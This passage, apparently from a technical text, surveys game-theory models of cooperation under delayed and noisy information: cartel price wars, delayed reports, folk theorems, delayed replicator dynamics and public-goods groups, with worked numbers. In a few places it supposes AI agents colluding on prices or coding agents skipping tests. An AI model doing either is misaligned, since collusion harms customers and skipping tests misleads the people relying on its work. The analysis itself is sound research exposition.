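In Green and Porter's example of an industry with weekly prices, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, and Green and Porter regard those estimates as presumptive evidence for the theory. They concede that few industries fit the model, because it requires stable conditions, identical products, and no way to punish one firm without hurting the rest.

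In this model, price wars sustain the cartel, and the alternation between high and low prices is part of the equilibrium. Economists had usually read repeated price wars as a sign that a cartel kept collapsing. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) later showed that firms can achieve the model's best symmetric equilibrium with only two output levels, so the switching doesn't come merely from Green and Porter's choice of a simple rule.

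This makes records of AI agents harder to interpret. A log with long stretches of cooperation and short bursts of defection might come from agents that can't settle on a strategy or from agents that are following a stable agreement. Pricing algorithms that learn under noisy demand, for example, could fit either explanation. The timing of the defections can help distinguish the two. In the simple version of Green and Porter's model, price wars start only because demand is noisy, so they begin at random times, though they all last equally long. In a limit cycle, both the length of the wars and the intervals between them would be regular.

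### When later news helps

With accurate information, a shorter delay makes cooperation easier. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) proved that a shorter delay can make cooperation harder when information is noisy. They compared three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter lag before players receive the accumulated reports. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less possible when the interest rate is low.

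For example, suppose the signal above, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, is reported in pairs at the end of every second round, and the players punish only if both reports are bad. If they both cooperate throughout, the chance of this is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and a single defection raises it to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The risk grows tenfold, just as it did with single reports, but one punishment now deters defection in two rounds, so false alarms reduce the average payoff per round by half as much. The best average payoff that joint punishments can sustain rises from 2.78 with single reports to about 2.89 with paired reports.

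The scheme depends on the delay. If the players saw the first report immediately and it was good, they would know that no punishment could follow from this pair, and both would defect in the second round. The scheme also needs very patient players, with a discount factor of about 0.98 instead of 0.71, because two bad reports in a row are so rare that the punishment has to be severe.

Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, find a similar benefit when reports arrive late one by one. A firm in their model sells to a series of customers who each buy once, and it is tempted to save effort. Customers learn the quality of past goods only after a lag. Full cooperation is worth 1 to the firm, and when the firm is patient enough, its best equilibrium payoff is

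1 − [1/(1 + E)] · G/(q/p − 1),

where G is its gain from shirking, p and q are the chances of a bad product with high and low effort, and E is the expected discounted wait until the first report of any kind arrives. A fixed lag of one round makes E nearly 1 for a very patient firm, which halves the loss. If half the reports arrive immediately and half arrive two rounds late, the mean lag is the same but E is only about 0.75, so 57% of the loss remains. A predictable lag is better than an erratic one of the same average length.

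None of this makes cooperation an equilibrium for impatient agents. Late reports help when noise is the main problem and the relationship is long. In a short relationship, the condition on δ^L fails first.

### Telling who defected

Price wars hurt every firm because the price does not reveal which one overproduced. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) showed that patient players can avoid most of this loss if the signal helps to identify who defected. They can then shift future payoffs from the likely defector to the others instead of lowering everyone's payoffs. The theorem's central condition is that, for some choice of actions, no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another.

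Suppose two coding agents work on one program and the only public signal is whether the build passes. A skipped test raises the chance of failure by the same amount whichever agent skipped it, so the build result doesn't help identify that agent, and the condition fails. If each agent's module has its own test results, the agents can use statistics to work out who is skipping tests, even when individual results are often wrong. Making signals better at identifying who defected can therefore help sustain cooperation more than making them more accurate.

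All of these schemes rely on a signal that everyone sees. Grim trigger is harder to sustain when signals are private. A player that sees a bad signal, and believes its partner is following the same rule, concludes that the signal was a mistake. The partner probably saw nothing wrong and will go on cooperating, so the player does better to ignore the signal than to set off mutual defection. But if players always ignore bad signals, nothing deters defection.

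Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found a way around this for the prisoner's dilemma in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002). Each player randomises so that its partner earns the same whatever the partner does. For example, let δ = 0.9 and suppose that a player cooperates with these probabilities:

| Player's own last move | Partner's last move | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
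| Cooperated | Cooperated | 1 |
| Cooperated | Defected | 7/9 |
| Defected | Cooperated | 2/9 |
| Defected | Defected | 1/9 |

The partner then expects an average of 3 if the player is about to cooperate and 2 if it is about to defect, whatever the partner does. If both use this rule, neither has any reason to guess what the other saw. Economists call such strategies belief-free. If misreadings are rare, small adjustments to the probabilities preserve this property. But a player that earns the same from every move has no incentive to keep randomising in exactly these proportions. A learning agent could drift away from them without losing anything at first.

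### Private signals that also arrive late

In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) studied players that receive signals at different times and do not know what the others have received. They divided the game into separate threads, like the interleaved games of tit for tat with late replies. If every signal arrives in time for a response L rounds later, the players run L threads and respond only to events in the same thread. By the time a thread comes round again, every player has the signals from its previous round, so the delay in effect disappears.

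Each thread gets only one round in L, which lowers its discount factor from δ to δ^L. With the noisy public signal above, grim trigger in each thread requires δ^L to be at least 0.71, so δ must be at least 0.93 for L = 5 and 0.97 for L = 10.

If lags can be arbitrarily long or some signals never arrive, no number of threads is certain to be enough. Fudenberg and colleagues still prove a folk theorem for two players with nearly perfect signals, provided lost signals are rare. For larger groups with noisy public signals, they let players report what they have seen in messages that travel much faster than the signals.

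Both theorems assume that every signal carries a timestamp showing which round it describes. Software can easily add one, but the agent has to use it. In the previous section, one pair of agents had all the information they needed but credited late payoffs to the wrong moves, and they lost the ability to recover.

### What the theorems leave out

The results in this section are theorems or calculations based on theorems, except for Friedman and Oprea's experiment, and none come from measuring AI systems. The theorems assume that players calculate correctly, carry out their strategies exactly and expect the others to do the same. They also usually assume that players know the payoffs and how likely each signal is after each action. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, relax that last assumption and give conditions under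 which a folk theorem still holds for public signals.

Some agents may not have a well-defined discount factor. A programmer usually sets δ explicitly for a reinforcement learner, but a language-model agent has no such setting, and its effective patience might depend on whether the prompt mentions future rounds. If so, its δ changes with the wording of its instructions, and we can't check whether the agent meets the condition δ ≥ 0.71 in general.

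A larger gap is that a folk theorem shows what players *can* sustain but doesn't predict what they will do. At δ = 0.9 in the example above, it is an equilibrium for both players to punish for four rounds, for both to punish for five, or for both to defect in every round. Agents that settle on different equilibria may do badly together, even if each strategy would work well against a copy of itself. If one agent punishes for four rounds and its partner for eight, the first returns to cooperating and earns nothing while the other is still defecting, and the mismatch is likely to produce another bad signal.

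Green and Porter wrote that a tacit agreement was logically possible in their model, but that the strategy was complex enough that they found it more natural to assume the firms had agreed on it explicitly. The theorems include no process by which players without such an agreement would find the same trigger and punishment. Agents that copy whatever worked recently, or adjust by trial and error, may never reach one of these equilibria, even when they are patient enough to sustain it.

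## Populations that copy success using old information

Agents that copy success occasionally compare their results with another agent's and adopt its strategy if it did better. They do not need to work out what other agents are planning. Operators can have the same effect, for example by giving their least profitable trading agents the instructions of the most profitable ones. If the results are old, agents copy what used to work. The findings below are theorems and calculations about mathematical models of populations, not measurements of AI systems.

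### The replicator equation with a delay

The standard model of copying is the replicator equation, a rule by which behaviours that earn more than average become more common. With two behaviours it is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[C(x) − D(x)],

where x is the fraction cooperating, and C(x) and D(x) are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often a cooperator meets a defector, since copying changes nothing when two agents already behave alike. The bracket is the payoff gap, which sets the direction and speed of copying. A gap of 1 multiplies the ratio of cooperators to defectors by about 2.7 in one unit of time.

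With a delay, agents compare payoffs from τ units of time ago:

dx/dt = x(t)(1 − x(t))[C(x(t − τ)) − D(x(t − τ))].

Tao and Wang analysed this equation in 1997. *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* (Alboszta and Miękisz, 2004) derives it from a model in which players meet at random and imitate each other.

### When old payoffs make the balance unstable

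Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation*, use a snowdrift game with R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0. Cooperators earn 1 + x on average and defectors earn 3x, so the gap is 1 − 2x and the fixed point is x = 1/2. Let u be the deviation from it, x − 1/2. The old gap is then −2u(t − τ), and x(1 − x) is close to 1/4, so near the fixed point

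u′(t) = −½ u(t − τ).

The same steps work for any snowdrift game and give u′(t) = −b u(t − τ), with

b = (T − R)(S − P)/(T − R + S − P).

The number b measures how strongly the population corrects a deviation. To find where disturbances stop dying out, we can look for an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks, u = cos(ωt). The left side becomes −ω sin(ωt) and the right side −b cos(ωt − ωτ). They match if ωτ = π/2 and ω = b. The fixed point is therefore stable if

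bτ < π/2

and unstable if bτ is larger. At the threshold, the delay is exactly a quarter of the period, so one full oscillation takes four times the delay. Mittal and colleagues' game has b = 1/2, a critical delay of π, or about 3.14, and a first oscillation with period 4π, or about 12.6. The snowdrift payoffs used earlier (3, 5, 1 and 0 for R, T, S and P) give b = 2/3 and a critical delay of 2.36.

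In a steady oscillation, x changes fastest as it passes through the fixed point, so the payoffs agents are comparing at that moment must have the largest gap. Those payoffs date from when x was furthest from the fixed point, a quarter of a cycle earlier. The delay is therefore a quarter of a cycle.

The population can overshoot even when the delay is too short to make it unstable. When bτ is below 1/e (about 0.37), the population returns to balance without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots but still settles. In Mittal and colleagues' game, those limits correspond to delays of 0.74 and 3.14.

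Only the product of b and τ matters, so whether a delay is long or short depends on how fast agents copy. In this model, doubling every payoff doubles the speed of copying and halves the critical delay. With up-to-date information, a deviation shrinks to 37% of its size in a time 1/b, and the critical delay is 1.57/b. A population that would recover that far in a day with current results can therefore cope with results up to about a day and a half old. If its agents copied half as fast, it could cope with results up to about three days old.

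### How far cooperation swings

Just above the critical delay, the oscillation settles into a stable limit cycle. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel, 2017) shows that the cycle's size grows with the square root of how far the delay exceeds the critical value, so even a small excess causes a large swing. Solving the delayed equation for Mittal and colleagues' snowdrift game gives the following cycles.

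| Delay | Lowest and highest share of cooperators | Period | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.14 | Settles at 50% | – | 1.50 |
| 3.17 (1% above critical) | 40% and 60% | 12.7 | 1.49 |
| 3.30 (5% above critical) | 29% and 71% | 13.2 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 3% and 97% | 20 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.02% and 99.98% | 40 | 1.10 |

Over a full cycle, the share of cooperators still averages exactly 50%. Long-run averages of cooperation alone therefore can't distinguish a settled population from one that keeps swinging between extremes, though the fall in payoffs would reveal the swings.

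The equation stops being realistic in the last row because it assumes an infinite population, where a share of 0.02% can always grow back. Among 1,000 agents, that share is less than one agent. If the last cooperator switches, there are no cooperators left to copy, and the population keeps defecting forever unless something other than imitation brings cooperation back. The population could also get stuck in full cooperation in the same way. Finite populations can still cycle, though. Miękisz and Wesołowski's *Stochasticity and Time Delays in Evolutionary Games* (2011) compares three models of finite populations with random events, and in two of them a stable cycle appears around the mixed state.

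### Why the prisoner's dilemma settles anyway

The snowdrift population swings because the payoff gap changes sign at the fixed point, so old results can point agents in the wrong direction.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap is always negative, meaning defectors always earn more. With the standard payoffs it is −(1 + x), so old results can misstate the size of defectors' advantage but never reverse it. Cooperation declines at any delay, and full defection stays stable. With Mittal and colleagues' payoffs for this game (R = 2, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), the gap is −1 at every x, so the delay has no effect.

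In the stag hunt, the payoff gap does change sign, but copying moves the population away from the balance point. Using old results slows this movement but doesn't reverse it. Of the three games, only the snowdrift game has a stable mixed state that a delay could destabilize.

### Late news and late copies

The delay described so far affects what agents know about the population. Alboszta and Miękisz call this a social delay and contrast it with a biological delay. In a biological delay, new players inherit the behaviour of parents that played τ units of time earlier, and each parent's payoff determines how many offspring it has. An operator would create a similar delay by launching new copies of its agents every month in proportion to what each had earned the month before.

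Suppose 80% of a population now cooperates in Mittal and colleagues' snowdrift game, but the payoffs in use date from when 20% did. Cooperators then earned 1.2 and defectors earned 0.6. Under a social delay, today's defectors respond to those old payoffs by continuing to switch to cooperation, which pushes the share of cooperators further above 50%. Under a biological delay, the old population also determines the number of newcomers of each type. The 20% who cooperated produce 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 offspring per member of the old population, and the 80% who defected produce 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Only a third of the newcomers cooperate, so they lower the share of cooperators.

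Alboszta and Miękisz prove that late arrivals cannot make the swings grow in their model, because the newcomers' share of cooperators always lies between their parents' share and the fixed point, or exactly at the fixed point. The mixed state is therefore stable at any biological delay, but a long enough social delay makes it unstable. Two populations of agents can have the same delay and the same payoffs, and only the one that uses old scores will oscillate.

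The effect of a delay can also depend on which payoffs are late. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) modelled two populations that play both among themselves and against each other in *Evolutionary games with two species and delayed reciprocity*. Late payoffs from games within a population led to oscillations once the delay was long enough, while late payoffs from games between the populations changed only how long cooperation took to settle.

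### Random switching and copying errors

Real agents sometimes switch behaviour at random or copy others badly, and Mittal and colleagues add both to the equation. Random switching at rate μ pulls the population towards an even split between cooperators and defectors, and it gives the prisoner's dilemma a mixed fixed point that it otherwise lacks. With their payoffs and μ = 0.1, about 9% of agents cooperate at that point.

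That mixed state could in principle oscillate, but a steady trickle of random switching is not enough to make it do so. Near a fixed point, the deviation now obeys

u′(t) = −m u(t) − b u(t − τ),

where m is the strength of the correction that depends on the present state. If m is at least as large as b, the fixed point is stable at any delay. If b is larger than m and the two add up to more than zero, it becomes unstable above

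τ = arccos(−m/b)/√(b² − m²).

With Mittal and colleagues' payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, the gap never changes, so b is zero. With the standard payoffs, b is positive, but m is larger than b at every rate of random switching, so the population still settles.

In the snowdrift game, random switching makes oscillations less likely because agents that switch at random aren't responding to old information. It adds m = 2μ, so μ = 0.1 raises the critical delay from 3.14 to 4.33. At μ = 0.25 or more, the balance is stable however long the delay.

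Mittal and colleagues also looked for stable cycles in the harmony game, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. They tried social and biological delays that affect both behaviours equally or only one of them. With their payoffs, they report cycles in these cases:

| Game | Social delay | Biological delay |
|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | Equal delays, or late payoffs for defectors only; no random switching or copying errors needed | None |
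| Stag hunt | Late payoffs for defectors only, with some random switching or copying errors | Equal delays, with about 90% of copies wrong in their example |
| Prisoner's dilemma | None | Equal delays, with 93% of copies wrong in their example |
| Harmony | None | Late payoffs for cooperators only, with about 99% of copies wrong in their example |

A copy is wrong if it does the opposite of what the original did. In the prisoner's dilemma without random switching, at least 92% of copies must be wrong. Agents that copy a successful defector would then almost always cooperate, which can hardly be called copying success.

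Mittal and colleagues present these cycles as a way for cooperation to evolve, since some cooperators always remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the delay explains little of this cooperation. When 93% of copies are wrong, the fixed point already has 57% cooperators without any delay, and the delay only makes that share oscillate.

The stag hunt result is easier to imagine in practice because only 1% to 13% of copies are wrong in the examples. But it requires defectors' payoffs to arrive late while cooperators' payoffs arrive immediately.

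Copying errors also make the overall level of payoffs matter. In ordinary game theory, adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing, but in this model higher payoffs lead to more copying and therefore more errors, which damp oscillations. For example, the snowdrift game with 10% of copies wrong (μ = 0.1) and late payoffs for defectors only can oscillate with the original payoffs, but adding 1.5 points to each payoff makes the balance stable at any delay. Researchers who add a constant to all rewards for convenience, or subtract one, could therefore accidentally remove or create a cycle.

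### Delays that vary

Delays usually vary from one result to the next. Ben-Khalifa and colleagues work out what happens when each payoff arrives after its own random delay. The table applies their formulas to the snowdrift game with b = 1/2.

| How delays vary | Mean delay above which the balance is unstable |
|---|---|
| Every payoff equally late | 3.14 |
| Ten random stages in a row | 3.59 |
| Any delay from zero to a maximum, all equally likely | 4.93 |
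| Three random stages in a row | 5.33 |
| Two random stages in a row | 8.00 |
| One random stage | Stable at any mean delay |

The length of each stage follows an exponential distribution, meaning that the stage's chance of ending at any moment doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. With more stages, the total delay varies less relative to its mean, and the critical value approaches that of a fixed delay.

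Varying the lag helps a copying population because some of the results are always recent, and the old ones come from different parts of the cycle and partly cancel out. The agents are then less likely to all make the same outdated correction at once. The opposite held in Obara and Bhaskar's model of a firm's reputation, where a predictable lag was better than an erratic one with the same mean because the next report had to come soon enough to deter the firm.

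If some payoffs arrive immediately and the rest arrive after a fixed delay, the population is stable at any delay as long as no more than half are late. This follows from the formula with m and b, since immediate payoffs contribute to m and late ones to b. In the same game, the critical delay is about 10.3 if 60% of payoffs are late, 4.7 if 80% are, and 3.14 if all are.

A small probability of delayed information can stabilise a population that would be unstable without it, but a large probability can be destabilising. Iijima's *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability* (2011) shows this for games like the snowdrift game, in which an agent does best by doing what others are not doing. The agents usually choose whichever action would give the highest payoff, with some randomness, rather than copying others.

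A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose agents see a deviation and overreact, so that next round the population is 1.2 times as far off on the other side. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing. Now let 20% of agents use information that is one round older. Those agents are reacting to a deviation on the opposite side, so they offset part of the overreaction:

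u(next) = −1.2 × [0.8 u(now) + 0.2 u(previous)].

After a single deviation of 1, the sequence is now −0.96, 0.68, −0.42, 0.24, and dies out. If 90% of agents use the older information, the swings grow again, though more slowly and with a longer period.

Delay therefore does not always destabilise. In this example, it helps because the agents overreact even to fresh information. In the replicator equation with a mixed fixed point like that of the snowdrift game, agents with fresh information never overshoot, so a delay has no oscillation to cancel.

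Mittal and colleagues also cite a 2012 paper by Iijima as showing that, in discrete time, the distribution of delays does not affect when stability changes. It does have an effect in Ben-Khalifa and colleagues' continuous-time equation. Anyone applying these results to a particular group of agents would therefore have to know how the agents update, as well as how delayed their information is.

### When defectors' results come later than cooperators'

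The effect of delay depends heavily on which payoffs are late. Defection may yield its payoff immediately while the benefits of cooperation take time, or a review process may delay the results of agents that have drawn complaints.

In Mittal and colleagues' snowdrift game, the critical delay falls from 3.14 to 1.74 when agents see cooperators' current payoffs but defectors' old ones, even though half of the information is now up to date. If only the cooperators' payoffs are late, the balance is stable at any delay. The difference arises because defectors' payoffs rise steeply as cooperation spreads, which discourages agents from switching to cooperation. Cooperators' payoffs also rise, which encourages further switching. When only defectors' payoffs are late, agents respond to the encouragement before the correction reaches them. The rule above, that no instability is possible if half of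 the payoffs are prompt, therefore holds only when lateness is unrelated to behaviour.

When biological delays differ between behaviours, the fixed points themselves change. Miękisz and Bodnar's *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (2021) shows that mixed states move, appear or disappear as the delays change. *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (Fic, Bastian and colleagues, 2024) reaches similar results with a simpler model, in which offspring wait in a "kindergarten" for a random time before they can play. In both models, the population can grow while offspring wait, so late offspring make up a smaller share of it when they join. A delay therefore hurts whichever behaviour it affects.

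One of Fic and colleagues' examples is a stag hunt in which a shared stag is worth 5 and a hare 3. Without delays, cooperation takes over if more than 60% of the population cooperates at the start. By their formula, that threshold falls to 35% if defectors' offspring wait one unit of time on average and cooperators' offspring do not wait. If instead cooperators' offspring wait a third of a unit on average and defectors' do not wait, the threshold reaches 100%, and full defection becomes the only stable outcome.

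A large enough difference in delay between strategies can in effect turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Miękisz and Bodnar's model, with standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs and players leaving at rate 1, suppose only defectors' offspring are delayed, by a time τ. Cooperators playing each other earn 3 each, so a population of them grows at rate 3 − 1 = 2. By the time a rare defector's offspring arrive, the population is e^(2τ) times larger, which reduces the effective temptation payoff from 5 to 5e^(−2τ). This is less than 3 if τ is above 0.26, and full cooperation is then stable. Full defection is also stable, since a lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing, so cooperation can take over only if enough agents cooperate at the start.

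## Groups deciding whether to contribute on old information

Huberman and Glance, in *Beliefs and Cooperation* (1994), studied agents that think ahead rather than copy success. Each agent decides whether to contribute to a public good by considering how long the group will last and how many others will follow its example. The agents know the rules of the game, but they learn about each other's contributions late and inaccurately. The results come from mathematical analysis and simulations of simple programs, not from measurements of people or AI systems.

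### How an agent decides

In every example below, a contribution costs c = 1 and produces a benefit of b = 2.5 for the n agents to share, so each agent earns 1.5 per unit of time if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does. Agents can't see each other's choices, but they can work out the number of contributors from their own payoffs. In a group of ten, a defector that earns 2 can infer that eight others contributed.

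This inference can be wrong because the payoff may reflect what the group did τ units of time ago. Agents can also act by mistake, since one that means to contribute does so only with probability p, and one that means to defect contributes with probability 1 − p. Huberman and Glance also describe these errors as misperceptions. Under either description, agents infer a level of cooperation that differs from the level the group intended.

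Agents reconsider their choices at random moments, α times per unit of time on average. They discount the future according to a horizon H, which is roughly how long they expect the game to continue. A horizon of 50 corresponds to a discount factor of 0.98 per unit of time.

The unusual part of the model is what agents believe about their own influence. Each agent thinks that contributing will encourage others to contribute and that defecting will encourage others to defect. The difference between these two imagined futures starts at 1/n, the agent's own contribution, and grows towards the whole group:

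difference after time t = 1 − (1 − 1/n)e^(−αEt/n).

The number E, between 0 and 1 here, measures how much influence the agent thinks it has. Dividing by n makes imitation slower in a larger group. The agent multiplies this difference by b, subtracts the cost c, and adds up the result over the future with the appropriate discount. The expected gain from contributing is

H(b − c) − Hb(n − 1)/(n + HαE).

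With n = 10, H = 10 and α = 1, this is −7.5 if the agent thinks it has no influence and 3.75 if E = 1. It is zero at E = 0.5. In general, an agent contributes if

E > (nc − b)/[Hα(b − c)].

The right-hand side is the influence an agent must think it has before contributing seems worthwhile. It rises with group size, and it falls if the horizon is longer or agents reconsider more often, because the expected imitation then arrives soon enough to matter.

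### Two beliefs about influence

Huberman and Glance focused on two ways E might depend on x, the fraction of agents cooperating. Under bandwagon beliefs, E = x. Agents think that contributors respond to their example and that defectors mostly don't, so they believe their influence is greatest when everyone contributes.

Under opportunistic beliefs, E = 4x(1 − x), which peaks when half the group contributes. Agents think that one more defector in a mostly cooperative group will change little. Huberman and Glance give the example of a public radio listener who hears that donations are coming in well and decides not to give this year.

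The table shows when an agent in a group of ten contributes, assuming α = 1.

| Horizon H | Influence required | Bandwagon agent contributes if it reads | Opportunistic agent contributes if it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.91 | More than 91% | 35% to 65% |
| 10 | 0.50 | More than 50% | 15% to 85% |
| 50 | 0.10 | More than 10% | 3% to 97% |

A bandwagon agent contributes only if enough others do, like a player in the stag hunt. An opportunistic agent also needs some contributors before it joins in, but it stops when there are too many, and this upper limit makes old information dangerous.

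### How large the group can be

E can't exceed 1 under either belief, so nobody contributes if the required influence is greater than 1. With accurate information, that happens when n exceeds

Hα(b/c − 1) + b/c.

For H = 50 and α = 1, the limit is 77 agents. Below a smaller critical size, cooperation is the only lasting outcome because a single contributor is enough to persuade the others. This critical size is 10 for bandwagon agents and 18 for opportunistic agents.

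Between these sizes, a group can settle into either a mostly cooperative state or a mostly defecting one. With occasional errors, one of the two is only metastable. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Diversity and Collective Action*, calculated which state lasts in the long run for bandwagon agents with H = 50. When errors are rare, groups of fewer than 40 agents end up mostly cooperating and larger groups end up mostly defecting, though either outcome can take a very long time.

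They call the state in which the group is most likely to be found after a very long time "optimal". The term is misleading because the agents still earn 1.5 each under full cooperation and nothing under full defection.

### Sudden outbreaks

To see how a metastable state ends, Huberman and Glance simulated two cooperative groups of six bandwagon agents merging into one group of twelve. The horizon is 9.5, τ = 1 and p = 0.93. Before the merger, an agent contributes if it believes that at least about a quarter of its group is contributing. After the merger, that threshold rises to two-thirds. Everyone is contributing when the groups merge, so no agent has a reason to stop.

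In the illustrated run, cooperation lasted for almost 4,000 time steps and then collapsed abruptly into full defection. Over many runs, cooperation lasted about 5,000 steps on average, with some groups collapsing in under 1,000 and others lasting more than 10,000. Recovery from defection would take many orders of magnitude longer.

The group does not deteriorate during those thousands of steps. An agent defects by mistake only if at least four of the twelve contributions appear to be missing. Under the model's rules, an agent in a fully cooperative group makes that mistake in about 0.4% of its decisions. It usually resumes contributing at its next decision, because the other eleven have kept contributing. Cooperation ends only when several agents make the mistake at nearly the same time, leaving too few contributors to persuade the rest.

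Lowering p from 0.93 to 0.91 raises the chance of a mistaken defection to about 1% and typically shortens cooperation from thousands of steps to hundreds. This small change has a large effect because cooperation collapses only when several mistakes occur together. For the same reason, the lifetime of cooperation grows roughly exponentially with group size, other things being equal, while the collapse itself takes time proportional to the logarithm of group size.

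A small group stuck in defection can start cooperating just as suddenly, as Glance and Huberman first described in *The outbreak of cooperation* (1993).

### The equation with a delay

For large groups, Huberman and Glance replace the individual agents with an equation for the average, which comes from earlier work on programs that share computing resources:

x′(t) = −α[x(t) − ρ(x(t − τ))].

Here ρ(x) is the probability that an agent prefers to contribute when it sees a past cooperation level of x. Agents reconsider their choices at rate α, so x moves towards ρ. At a fixed point, x = ρ(x), so the share of agents that want to contribute equals the share that already do.

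Whether delay makes a fixed point unstable depends on the slope of ρ there, which we can call s. If s = −2, an extra 1% of contributors makes 2% fewer of the agents want to contribute. For a small deviation u from the fixed point,

u′(t) = −αu(t) + αs·u(t − τ).

As with the copying populations, we can look for an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks, u = cos(ωt). Substituting it and matching the cosine and sine terms gives two conditions:

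cos(ωτ) = 1/s and ω = −αs·sin(ωτ).

A cosine is never greater than 1 or less than −1, so there is no solution if s is between −1 and 1, and the fixed point is stable at every delay. If s is below −1, it becomes unstable above

τ = arccos(1/s)/[α√(s² − 1)].

For s = −2, the critical delay is about 1.21/α. The group can therefore cope with information that is slightly older than the average time between an agent's decisions. For s = −10, it can cope only with information about a sixth as old as that. (The formula is the same as the one for copying agents that also switch at random, with α as the immediate correction and −αs as the late one.)

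Bandwagon groups pass this test at every delay because their agents never become less willing to contribute when others contribute more, so s is never negative. At the mostly cooperative and mostly defecting fixed points, s is between 0 and 1. At the fixed point between them, s is above 1, which makes it unstable even with current information. That point is only the boundary between the two outcomes.

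An opportunistic group has a fixed point near full defection that is also stable at every delay. Its more cooperative fixed point lies near the upper limit at which agents start to free-ride. Because ρ falls steeply there, a long enough delay makes the group oscillate.

### How opportunistic groups swing

Suppose the group is very large, and its agents read the old level of cooperation with perfect accuracy and contribute if it was between 15% and 85%. Let α = 1 and τ = 1. When cooperation rises past 85%, the agents don't see this for one unit of time, so they keep switching to contribution until the level reaches about 95%. After that, everyone who reconsiders defects. This continues for one unit of time after cooperation falls back below 85%, which lowers it to 31%. The agents then start contributing again.

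Solving the equation gives a cycle of about 3.6 time units, over which cooperation averages 70%. With up-to-date information, cooperation would stay at about 85%.

Huberman and Glance simulated this case with ten agents, H = 10, τ = 1 and p = 0.99, and found large oscillations. The oscillations were less regular than the equation predicts because each agent is a tenth of the group. In a similar group with p = 0.95 and negligible delay, the number of contributors stayed around eight, usually moving by no more than one.

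With a shorter horizon (H = 5.5, τ = 4, p = 0.9), the group alternated between long periods when nearly everyone defected and periods when cooperation rose and fell in a way that Huberman and Glance identify as chaos.

At this horizon, agents contribute only when they think that four, five or six of the ten are contributing. A group that reacts four time units late easily overshoots this narrow range in both directions, and if the number of contributors falls far enough, everyone may stop contributing. Under the model's rules, an agent in a fully defecting group has about a 1.3% chance of misreading the level as four to six contributors. Enough of these errors close together can restart the swings.

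The evidence for the switching is clearer than the evidence for chaos. Huberman and Glance found chaotic solutions of the delayed equation, but the simulation has only ten agents and frequent errors, and randomness alone could make its movements look irregular. They don't report how quickly two nearly identical histories diverge, which is the usual test for chaos. Their warning about averages holds whether or not the simulation is chaotic, because if a group spends half its time near zero cooperation and half its time swinging, its average describes neither phase.

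### Why noise both helps and hurts

Independent errors in reading the level of cooperation can stop the oscillations. If every agent reads the level accurately, they all start to free-ride when it passes the 85% limit. If they misread it independently, some start to free-ride at a true level of 75% while others keep contributing at 90%. The group then responds gradually, which makes the slope of ρ less steep.

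The next table applies the slope test to opportunistic groups of ten with H = 10 and α = 1. It treats the misreadings as normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation for so few agents.

| Accuracy p | Share intending to contribute at the fixed point | Slope s | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83% | −7.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 82% | −3.4 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 83% | −2.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.80 | 86% | −1.05 | 8.7 |
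| 0.79 | 86% | −0.98 | Stable at any delay |

With a delay of 1, the group oscillates at 95% accuracy but not at 90%. This agrees with Huberman and Glance, who found that enough uncertainty stabilises an opportunistic group regardless of the delay.

But the same errors make metastable cooperation shorter-lived. In the merged group of twelve, lowering accuracy by two percentage points cut its duration from thousands of steps to hundreds. Noise therefore makes cooperation less vulnerable to delay but more likely to end by chance. Which effect matters more depends on whether agents become less willing to contribute as others contribute more, and on whether defection prevails in the long run.

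Noise can also help a metastable group escape from defection. Bruggeman and Sprik, in *Cooperation for public goods under uncertainty*, use a different model to argue that people can achieve cooperation under high uncertainty, for example when protesters confront a dictatorship and can't rely on norms or reputations. With enough noise, however, there is no separate defecting state to escape from. In the bandwagon groups with H = 50, errors remove the distinction between the cooperative and defecting states at an accuracy of about 0.59, and every group has a single mixed fixed point.

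Deliberately adding errors to stop oscillations has a cost if the errors are failed contributions. In the table, lowering p from 0.99 to 0.80 reduces the share that actually contributes from 82% to 72%, even though slightly more agents intend to. Diversity has a similar stabilising effect, at a similar cost. If agents differ in how much cooperation they require, Huberman and Glance show that the spread in their requirements, σ′, combines with the spread in their readings, σ:

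total spread = √(σ² + σ′²).

Suppose that in the opportunistic group with 99% accuracy, the point at which agents start to free-ride varies between agents with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The slope flattens from −7.9 to about −2.0, and the critical delay rises from 0.22 to 1.2. But the share that contributes falls from 82% to about 75%, roughly as much as if errors had flattened the slope equally. The burden also becomes unequal, because some agents always free-ride and others always contribute, whereas identical agents take turns free-riding.

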